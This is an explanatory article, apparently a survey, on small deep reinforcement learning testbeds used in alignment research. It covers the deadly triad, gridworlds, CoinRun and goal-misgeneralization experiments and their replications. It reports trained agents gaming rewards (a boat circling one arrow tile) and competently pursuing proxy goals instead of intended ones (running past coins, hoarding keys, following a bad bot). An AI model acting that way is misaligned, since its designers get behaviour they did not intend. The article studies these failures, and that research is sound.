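# Small deep reinforcement learning testbeds as a bridge between alignment theorems and frontier models

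## What small testbeds are and why tabular theorems may fail in networks

A small deep reinforcement learning testbed is a simple simulated world, usually a grid or an arcade-style video game, paired with a neural network small enough to train many times on modest hardware. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, use such testbeds to check theoretical predictions. Much of the theory concerns agents that are easier to reason about than neural networks because they either keep a table with a separate number for every situation they can meet or always act perfectly, while the systems people build do neither. In a testbed, a researcher can replace the table with a network, leave the rest of the problem mostly unchanged, and see whether the predicted behaviour still occurs.

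### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. Its standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function and a starting state drawn at random. At every time step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, until the episode ends. The return is the total reward of the episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount g between 0 and 1, the return is the first reward plus g times the second plus g² times the third, and so on. In the game used in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a mouse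 earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese. With g = 0.98, arriving on the tenth step is worth about 0.83 and arriving on the twentieth about 0.68, so the mouse earns a higher return by arriving sooner. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and a policy's regret is how far its expected return falls below that maximum.

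Learning algorithms come in two broad families. Value-based methods estimate the return that will follow from each state or action. Q-learning keeps such an estimate for every action in every state, and after each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus g times the highest estimate in the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy (always take the action with the highest estimate) from data that another policy produced, whereas an on-policy method learns about the policy the agent is currently following. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run it for a while and then raise the probability of actions that were followed by high returns. REINFORCE, the basic version, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice in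 the games described below, are both on-policy. PPO adds a "critic" that estimates values to steady the updates, and it limits how much one round of training can change the policy.

### What a table guarantees and a shared weight does not

In a tabular method, each update changes only one entry. If the worst entry in the table is wrong by E, any target is wrong by at most g times E on average, because the reward is observed and only the next state's estimate, which is multiplied by the discount factor g, can be wrong. Each update therefore pulls an entry towards a target that is, on average, less wrong than the worst entry. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the errors shrink to zero, whichever policy chose the actions. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*,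 give this independent storage of values as the reason why off-policy learning with a table does not diverge.

A network computes all its values from one set of weights, so a correction meant for one state also changes the values of other states. This is function approximation, and it breaks the argument in the last paragraph. It is also the reason to use a network, since an agent must apply what it learned on earlier levels to play one it has never seen.

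The smallest example has two states. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published it in 1997, and van Hasselt and colleagues use it to build intuition. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The learner describes the first state by the number 1 and the second by the number 2, and multiplies each by a single weight w. Its estimates are w and 2w. Setting w to 0 would make both exactly right, so the learner has no trouble representing the answer. Now update only the first state, with step size a. The target is g times 2w, the current estimate is w, and the new weight is

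w + a(2gw − w) = w × (1 + a(2g − 1)).

With a = 0.1 and g = 0.9, the factor is 1.08, so w grows about 2,200-fold after 100 updates. Any discount above one half makes w grow, and a smaller step size only slows the growth.

Give a table the same starting estimates, 1 and 2, and the same updates:

| Updates of the first state | Table, first state | Table, second state | Shared weight, first state | Shared weight, second state |
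|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 2 | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 2 | 2.16 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 2 | 2,200 | 4,400 |

The first update is the same in both cases: the target is 1.8 and the estimate rises from 1 to 1.08. In the table, the target stays at 1.8 because the update doesn't change the second entry, and the first entry converges to it. With a shared weight, raising the first estimate also raises the second, so the target is now 1.94. Each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate, so the gap between them keeps growing.

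The table's answer of 1.8 is also wrong, but the error is bounded, and updating the second state removes it. In the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the second state leads back to itself, so each update of its table entry shrinks that entry by 1%, and the first entry follows it towards 0. Under the shared weight, each update of the second state multiplies w by 0.96. If updates alternate between the two states, w still grows by about 3.7% per pair. It begins to shrink only if the second state gets two updates for each update of the first. An on-policy learner automatically avoids this growth because the agent spends most of its time in the second state and updates it correspondingly often.

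So the explosion needs function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call the combination the deadly triad.

### The search for divergence in deep agents

By 2018, the deep Q-network (DQN) posed a puzzle because it had all three ingredients of the triad and still learned to play many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues checked for exploding value estimates in 336 variants of DQN, training each variant three times on each of 57 games, for about 20 million frames per run. With rewards clipped between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so any estimate beyond 100 is certainly wrong. They called such estimates soft divergence.

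Value estimates did not grow without bound in any run, but soft divergence was common. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw it in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, and in 94% of runs that bootstrapped after a single step, compared with 21% of those that bootstrapped after ten. Estimates often exceeded a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves the same way when it is given a second learnable parameter. Its values seem to diverge at first, then recover and settle at 0.

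They also expected larger networks to diverge less because they would distinguish states better, more as a table does. With plain Q-learning, however, 67% of runs with larger networks showed soft divergence, compared with 53% of runs with small ones, although the larger networks played better. This is weak evidence about scale in general, because all of the networks were tiny by present standards and the trend was much less clear for more stable variants of the algorithm. It does count against the idea that extra capacity alone restores the tabular guarantee.

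DQN's remedy was to bootstrap on a separate copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. In the two-state example the copy only delays the divergence, but later remedies are better. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that a modified version of this method converges for linear learners when combined with a penalty on large weights. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyzes why normalizing a network's layers stabilizes training, and presents a Q-learning method that needs no second copy. Runaway values are still a problem, and *AdamO* (2026) proposes a new optimizer to counter them in offline learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot go back to the environment to correct itself.

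Most alignment testbeds use PPO or REINFORCE, so this kind of explosion is not the failure to expect in them. The example is still useful because it shows that a single shared weight can reverse the conclusion of a sound argument about tables. Sharing weights also has less obvious effects. For a state the agent never visited, a table keeps its initial value, while a network gives an answer shaped by everything it learned elsewhere. That answer may look competent, but a proof about tables does not establish that it is the one the designer wanted.

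### What separates a theorem from a trained network

Shared weights are one of several gaps between tabular theorems and trained networks. The theorems' premises vary, but a few recur, and a trained network typically violates more than one of those.

Many results describe an optimal agent. Elliott and colleagues note that any theoretical guarantees of alignment that do exist assume training came close enough to an optimal policy. In practice, training stops when the budget runs out or the learning curve looks flat. A policy with slightly less return than the optimal one may behave quite differently, and experimenters can often establish only that the return is close to optimal.

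Convergence proofs for tabular methods also assume a finite set of states, each visited infinitely often. By contrast, the level generator in CoinRun, a game described below, can produce about 4.3 billion levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on an unrestricted supply of these levels. It encountered roughly 2 million of them in 256 million steps, or about 0.05% of the total, and saw most of those only once.

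The usual formalism also takes the reward function as given and assumes that it captures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues deliberately dropped that assumption. In their environments, the agent sees a reward function, but the experimenters score the agent with a hidden "performance function" that captures what they actually want. In one environment, a boat earns 3 points each time it crosses an arrow tile in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps around the track, but it can earn just as much by going back and forth over a single arrow. A proof that an algorithm maximizes reward would be correct here, but it wouldn't show that the boat completes laps.

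A network has an inductive bias, a built-in preference among policies that fit the training experience equally well. This bias comes from the architecture, the optimizer and the input encoding, and a table has almost none. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it largely determines which goal an agent learns when several goals would have earned the same reward in training. If they are right, a correct reward function is not enough to ensure that the agent learns the intended goal, and some agents in their experiments competently pursued the wrong one.

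The last premise is the learning process. Theorists often analyse a learner they can define in a line or two. Elliott and colleagues prove their results for a Bayesian learner, which holds a probability distribution over all settings of the network's weights and updates it as evidence comes in. The network in their experiments has only one setting at a time, which gradient descent adjusts in small steps. They say the exact relation between the two processes is an open problem.

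Some premises are easy to satisfy by design. The proof by Elliott and colleagues needs a condition that holds, for example, when each action has a fixed result and the network can represent an optimal policy. A grid with a mouse and a cheese easily meets the first of these requirements. Much of the appeal of small worlds is that the experimenter can make most of a theorem's premises true and watch what happens when the rest fail.

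### Gridworlds, Procgen and CoinRun

Gridworlds are the simplest testbeds. Those of Leike and colleagues measure at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent moves left, right, up or down, stays put if it walks into a wall, loses 1 point per step, and in several of the environments earns 50 for reaching a goal cell. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agents' networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and were trained for 1 million steps. Function approximation still affected training at this scale. The environments do not discount rewards, but Leike and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.99 to keep the value estimates from diverging. They also discarded the worst quarter of each agent's 20 runs because results varied so much.

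A gridworld can also be small while the network is not. In the gridworld used by Elliott and colleagues, a mouse and cheese can be arranged in 14,520 ways in an 11-by-11 room. A table could easily handle that many states, but they trained a network with 15 convolutional layers (the kind used for images) for 5 billion steps per run. Its layer sizes add up to about 200,000 weights. They chose this mismatch deliberately, because with so few states they can calculate the exact regret of the network's policy at any point in training instead of estimating it from sample games.

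SafeLife is a more elaborate grid game with generated levels and the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Researchers use it to measure how much an agent disturbs patterns unrelated to its task.

Procgen has more visual and tactical variety. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced this suite of 16 arcade-style games, built at OpenAI. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. An algorithm generates each level from a random seed, which controls the layout, the artwork, and when and where objects appear. The standard training run is 200 million steps of PPO, or 25 million in an easier mode.

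Testbeds such as Procgen generate their levels to stop agents from memorizing them. The Procgen team trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as older Atari benchmarks do. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the team shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents needed as many as 10,000 different training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The network also has to be large enough. A basic three-layer design that was common in Atari research almost completely failed to train on Procgen. The team's default was a larger type of convolutional network, which Elliott and colleagues later adapted for their mouse. A network of this type has around 600,000 weights when used on Procgen's images. "Small" in this literature therefore means hundreds of thousands of weights,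 whereas large language models have billions.

CoinRun is the Procgen game that alignment researchers have used most. It is also the oldest, since Cobbe and colleagues released it on its own a year before the rest. In this side-scrolling platform game, the character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right, with deadly stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms in between. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin, 10 points in the version that Langosco and colleagues used. The level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. In the original study, agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000 training levels.

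The rules contain an ambiguity that later work exploited. Procedural generation varies only what its designers chose to vary, and the standard generator always puts the coin at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore call for the same behaviour in every level it produces. An agent could train on all 4.3 billion levels with a correct reward, and the data would still not determine which rule it should have learned.

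### From an idealized learner to a real one

Some testbed experiments don't begin with a theorem. Leike and colleagues built environments to make known problems concrete, and Langosco and colleagues set out to show that a suspected failure occurs. For experiments that do begin with a theorem, Elliott and colleagues give the clearest description of the method. Researchers first analyse an idealized learning process that keeps the core of deep reinforcement learning but is simple enough to study mathematically. They then predict what they would see in a real network if similar principles drove its training, and train real networks to test those predictions.

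Their own paper follows the recipe. The idealized process is a Bayesian learner, which favours simple policies over complex ones but gives less weight to high-regret policies as it sees more episodes. They used the mathematics to predict that training should move in sudden jumps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. They then trained the mouse many times with different seeds, measured regret and complexity during training, and observed the jumps.

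A result like this is meant to provide evidence that the idealized process is a partial model of the real one, but it does not extend the proof to networks. The strength of the evidence depends on which part of the prediction is confirmed. Other researchers had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in stages, so finding stages again is weak evidence for this particular theory. The second part of the prediction, that a specific measure of complexity should rise at each jump, is far less likely to come true by chance, so it should be given the most weight.

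A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The theory may be wrong about networks, the run may have been too short, or the network may have lacked the capacity the theorem assumes. Training takes little compute, so the experimenter can vary run length and capacity one at a time and repeat the run with new seeds. The diagnosis also depends on the environment. In the mouse's room, Elliott and colleagues can compute the optimal return and rule out measurement error. In CoinRun nobody can list the states, so performance is always an average over a sample of levels, and a small discrepancy between theory and experiment may be only noise.

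## Demonstrations that a network can learn the wrong goal

Until 2021, the claim that a trained agent might keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal rested on arguments and a few proposed experiments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described one such experiment in a forum post in September 2019. Researchers would train an agent to reach the exit of small mazes, with a green arrow marking every exit, then put it in a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. An agent that had learned too little would get lost, and one that had learned the intended goal would find the exit. Hubinger wanted to know whether an agent might instead cross the larger maze skilfully and go to the arrow.

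Within days, Matthew Barnett suggested a second game on the same forum. An agent walks through a maze of keys and chests. Any key opens any chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. During training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent that hunts for keys will keep running into chests and do well. Barnett predicted that such an agent would keep collecting keys in a maze with many keys and few chests. He compared this behavior to the human appetite for calories, which made sense when food was scarce.

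In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of related proposals, Hubinger suspected that an ordinary network might not be enough to produce the failure and that the agent might need a built-in optimization step. This was because he thought of the failure as one that occurs in systems that search for ways to reach an objective. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to the maze proposal that learned rules of thumb could fail in the same way without any search.

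Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built versions of both games in Procgen and added a third experiment in CoinRun. Their agents were plain convolutional networks with no memory or search component, and they failed as Shah had guessed. The version published in 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has more measurements and a formal definition.

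### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 standard levels, where the coin was always at the far right. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level, where there was no longer any reward.

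An agent that isn't pursuing coins will still pick some up by accident, which makes the score harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues therefore included a baseline with an invisible coin. Any invisible coin an agent collects is luck, so only a higher collection rate with a visible coin would suggest that the agent is pursuing it.

The CoinRun agent scores poorly on the reward function it was trained on, so a badly chosen reward can't explain its failure. By contrast, the boat in the gridworld of Leike and colleagues earns plenty of reward by circling a single arrow, without doing what its designers want.

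Koch and colleagues also tested how much contrary evidence it takes to prevent the failure. They trained agents with the coin in a random position in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, then tested all of them with the coin always in a random position. Episodes in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end became rarer as the share of random coins grew. Randomizing the coin in 2% of levels, which is still about 2,000 levels in a set of 100,000, was enough to cut these episodes to roughly a third. Episodes in which the agent died or got stuck became more common, perhaps because fetching a coin from an awkward spot is harder than running past it. Later work, covered below, looks at how rare the contrary evidence can be before training stops correcting the agent.

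The original agent might instead have learned to reach the end of the level or to move right, since both describe its behaviour well. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. PPO's critic, however, gave its highest value estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies, moving right in the policy and being at the wall in the critic.

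### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

A low score does not by itself show that an agent is pursuing a goal. The CoinRun agent's score also drops if the experimenters distort the contrast of the image, because the agent can no longer play. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues say that a policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and the paths it takes there are better explained by an agent pursuing some reward than by a device that optimizes nothing.

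The distinction comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turned an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a calculation. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent is described by what it optimizes. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by assuming it wants to reach the ground. For the network in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of weights, and "it wants to win" is much shorter. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

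To compare the two explanations, write τ for a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did. The likelihood of τ under each explanation is a weighted average:

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) p(τ | R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ η(d) p(τ | d), summed over possible devices d

The weights η are prior probabilities, fixed before anyone looks at the behaviour. The term p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. The calculation averages over all values of ε, so an occasional mistake counts only a little against the agent explanation. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

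Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Each accessible square was a possible goal, with equal prior weight. A device could see only what kind of square lay ahead in the direction of its last move. They then constructed four kinds of path, three of which take the shortest route to a target. The fourth imitates a policy that has memorized one route. The policy starts somewhere unfamiliar and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses the memorized route, which it then follows.

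| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. As intended, the path to the old place counts as the work of an agent and the wandering path does not. This is a modest check, because the experimenters scripted all four kinds of path to be clear-cut. They did not run the calculation on CoinRun. They say it quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. So in the Procgen games, the judgement that an agent is goal-directed rests on watching it play and counting where it ends up.

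The choice of prior can also decide whether the same behaviour is better explained by an agent or a device. Suppose a figure is already heading right across an empty floor and moves right ten more times. The device model that Orseau and colleagues used in their own gridworld gives those ten moves a probability of 1/286. A goal for which right is always the single best move gives them 1/11. If that goal is the only one that fits among four equally likely goals, the agent explanation gives the moves a probability of about 1/44, which is 6.5 times the device model's. If it is the only one that fits among 400, the probability falls to about 1/4,400, which is about one-fifteenth of the device model's. An agent that always moves right is this literature's equivalent of the thermostat, a simple device that can also be described as having a goal. "Always moves right" is also a fair description of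 the CoinRun agent as it passes through the wall.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right about the definition, but it only slightly weakens the experiments. We can see that the CoinRun agent plays well and leaves the coin behind without settling whether it really has a goal. The first half of the definition is even less precise. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls it semi-formal because Langosco and colleagues never say how low the reward has to be.

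### Corners, colours and keys

The maze experiment is a variation on Hubinger's idea. A mouse is trained to find cheese that is always in the upper right corner. In tests where the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse ignores it and goes to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed within a region around the corner, making the region larger for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions ignored the cheese less often in the test.

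In both CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent could have learned either a visual feature (the coin or the cheese) or a direction, and it learned the direction. Koch and colleagues suggest that this is because the direction is simpler in terms of actions: the policy only has to keep pushing the same way. To see what happens without that shortcut, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. (The 2021 version describes the objects differently, as a yellow gem in training and then a yellow star or a red gem, but the preference for colour is the same.)

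Neither choice in this test is a mistake, because the training doesn't determine whether colour or shape matters. The result therefore shows an inductive bias more than a failure. It is also weak evidence that networks generally prefer colour. A hundred trials are enough to establish what one trained network does, but they provide little evidence about networks trained from other seeds. Later researchers have also offered another interpretation of this preference.

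Keys and chests is the least artificial of the set. In the other games the proxy is perfect during training, so the agent cannot tell it from the goal. Here the reward distinguishes them, because picking up a key earns nothing until the agent opens a chest with it. The team trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. This detour delays the reward and so lowers the discounted return. Occasionally the agent even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

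Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learns to pursue keys because they are a more frequent target than chests and still correlate with reward. But "collect keys" describes this agent less exactly than "go right" describes the one in CoinRun, since this agent also opens chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar game with a mouse as the agent, reports that a proxy goal is hard to define there. It instead records how many keys the mouse carries. At most three chests were within reach in its test levels, so carrying a fourth key suggests that the mouse gives keys too much priority.

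### A replication and more examples

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) soon replicated the main result in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained CoinRun agents with ten different seeds and tested them over 1,000 episodes, again with an invisible coin as a check. The agents trained with the coin at the end of the level ran to the end and stayed there until the episode timed out with no reward. But when the training coins were spread over the last 20% of the level, the agents learned to get the coin wherever it was, even in the first 80%, where no training coin had been.

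The network learned to get the coin once a modest spread of coin positions made going to the end of the level a worse strategy. Together with the 2% result, this suggests that the original failure depends on a nearly perfect correlation between the coin and the end of the level in training. That is reassuring for designers who know which correlation to break, but CoinRun's designers created this one unintentionally and had no particular reason to notice it before someone moved the coin.

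Shah and colleagues also use a somewhat different definition, which requires that the model still be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. They count it as capable if a small amount of further tuning would get it to do so. Langosco and colleagues require only that the behaviour looks like the pursuit of some goal. An agent that ran competently to the right but had lost the ability to reach the coin would meet the second definition but not the first.

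In their other small examples, different things change between training and test. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it, unless it carries a shield, which destroys the monster and is used up. In training episodes of only 25 steps, monsters are usually still around, so shields are worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent eventually destroys all the monsters but keeps collecting shields it can't use. An agent trained on 100-step episodes switches almost entirely to apples once the monsters are gone. As with the keys, the proxy is something that was useful and no longer is, and here a longer episode was enough to reveal the problem.

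Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase. The agent learns continually while it chops trees for reward, and the fewer trees are left, the more slowly new ones grow. Chopping as fast as possible is a good policy while the agent is unskilled, but it wipes out the forest once the agent gets better at chopping. The trees eventually return and the agent learns to chop sustainably, but Shah has pointed out that it could never learn this if extinction were permanent. An agent that never stops learning can therefore correct itself only if it can try again after its mistakes.

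In the example from research on cultural transmission (learning by following others), an agent in a 3D world must visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often has an expert companion that knows the order, and it learns to follow. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a very bad order, the agent followed the bot too. According to the notes to the videos published with *Goal Misgeneralization*, it did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent receives its rewards as part of its observations, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong. The failure arose unintentionally in a project with another purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* also reports a case in a large language model, which is covered in the later discussion of such models.

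### What the demonstrations could settle

Before anyone ran the CoinRun experiment, Hubinger raised the obvious objection that if two goals are indistinguishable in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent learns the wrong one. Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but they reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard and that realistic environments probably contain many such proxies too. Their reply is good but incomplete. In 2019 it was also unclear whether a network would stay competent in the changed environment, and the experiments showed that a network trained with a correct reward can stay competent while pursuing a different goal.

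When Koch and colleagues announced the first version in 2021, they wrote that they hoped to convince the wider machine-learning community, especially researchers who study how systems behave out of distribution, that the problem exists. They added that many alignment researchers might already find it obvious. Out-of-distribution research had mostly studied systems that break down in unfamiliar conditions. Koch and colleagues argued that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm, because incompetence limits the damage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, later used the CoinRun agent to explain how a correct reward can still produce a wrong goal.

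An existence proof of this kind doesn't show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed most of their examples to exhibit it, so those examples are nearly useless for estimating a rate. The case that arose by accident shows only that the rate is above zero. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), a summary of the work, they ask others to investigate how likely the failure is in practice.

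The demonstrations also don't allow anyone to predict which proxy a new agent will adopt. The 2021 paper lists factors that should favour a proxy, such as being simpler than the true reward or giving more frequent feedback. "Go right" and "collect keys" fit that list, but this is weak support because the team chose these games expecting them to produce a proxy. The list also includes a conjecture that larger networks may be less prone to the failure when the true reward is hard to predict, because they can model it better.

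## Replications and inspections of the trained networks

The demonstrations rely on a few trained networks and on the experimenters' interpretation of what those networks were doing. In a small testbed, other researchers can easily check both by training the same agent hundreds of times with different seeds, and by examining the inside of a single network and changing its parts. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), which studies when an agent should ask for help, reproduced the CoinRun result. Its agent again jumped over a coin in the middle of the level and kept heading right. The colour and maze results look different on closer inspection.

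### Retraining the colour-or-shape agent

In the colour experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) began by running the original code and noticed a fault in the test. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, a square shrinks to two or three pixels across, and a thin object can disappear. The line was invisible in about half of a sample of 100 levels, and the gem in only about 20%. When the agent can't see the red line, going to the gem doesn't show that it prefers colour to shape.

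They therefore built a simpler version, a 5-by-5 maze with no dead ends and objects in pure colours, where an episode ends when the agent reaches either object. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes.

In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured competence by the average number of steps to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for the line steps on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

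Most of the agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, which is hard to explain if they had simply learned to pursue yellow things.

Their explanation comes from how computers store colour. An image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, known as colour channels. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so a network can find a yellow line by using the red channel alone or the green channel alone, and either works in training. Suppose it uses the green channel and the background is black. A red line doesn't appear in that channel at all, so the agent sees only the gem. A green line does appear, and it also has the familiar shape. If this account is right, the choices should depend on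 the channel as follows:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Sees both, goes to the line | Sees only the gem |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both, goes to the line |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed the different results for red and green lines in the first experiment to the mazes' textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. To check, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly, although many had no strong preference. Only the seed differed between agents, so the channel each one came to rely on depended on chance in training.

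The table also implies that agents that prefer a green line to a red line should prefer the gem to a red line. They generally did, and one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. This is decent support, but it leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well.

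Another result fits the account badly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. In that channel a yellow line looks identical to the training line, so the agents should have preferred it to a red gem. About half chose the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why. Perhaps some of these agents had learned to look for red without green, which would be a real preference for colour. The paper's abstract attributes the original behaviour to the choice of channel, but its conclusion attributes only part of the behaviour to that choice, which seems closer to the evidence.

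The largest batch was 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. The researchers tested them on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for oddities. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. A search like this will find some flukes, but 1,000 test levels per pair are enough to establish a strong preference in a given agent. Training only ten agents would give about a 2% chance of producing any particular one-in-512 case.

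### Inside the CoinRun networks

CoinRun raises a similar question about what the network responds to. The policy that Langosco and colleagues trained went straight through the end wall, while its critic assigned high value to the wall itself. This is surprising because the two share most of their network, including all the convolutional layers that process the image. They probably disagreed because the critic was trained to predict reward, which always came at the wall, while the policy was trained to choose actions, and moving right was nearly always a good one. No training level continued past the wall, so training never required the two to agree there.

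PPO uses the critic only during training, so the critic cannot make the agent return to the wall during a test. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could therefore learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

Langosco and colleagues also calculated how strongly each pixel affects the critic's value estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. The resulting maps are hard to interpret, though, and deadly saws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. The researchers conclude only that the wall appears more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

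Editing a network gives firmer evidence, because the experimenter can see what changes. In 2020, before the goal misgeneralization experiments, researchers edited a CoinRun network they had trained for about 2 billion steps. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found activity patterns that matched particular objects, including saws, enemies and coins. They then altered the weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of object and tested each version on 10,000 levels. Blindness to saws raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76% and barely affected other losses. Blindness to enemies moving left raised the losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. When the researchers instead made the saws invisible in the game, the original network lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

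Someone watching the edited agent run into a saw couldn't tell whether it had stopped seeing saws or stopped avoiding them. Similarly, an agent that runs past a coin may have failed to recognize it or may not have been pursuing it. This network did recognize coins, at least at the end of a level. Its estimate of success once rose from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin. But the researchers never moved the coin, so their results don't show whether the agent would have pursued one elsewhere.

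They also found that they could interpret the network only if it had trained on many different levels. Networks trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of those levels but only 62–64% of new ones, and one network seemed to have memorized how many steps remained. Two researchers each rated the features of two such networks and judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable. Networks trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new levels, and the share of features judged interpretable rose to between 70% and 96%. These interpretability figures are only illustrative, because the raters could partly guess which network they were looking at and the team stopped once the trend seemed clear.

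The team hypothesized that understandable features tend to form for whatever varies across the training levels. If so, a CoinRun network would probably learn to represent obstacles wherever they are, but not the coin's position separately from the end of the level.

### The mouse that goes to the corner or the cheese

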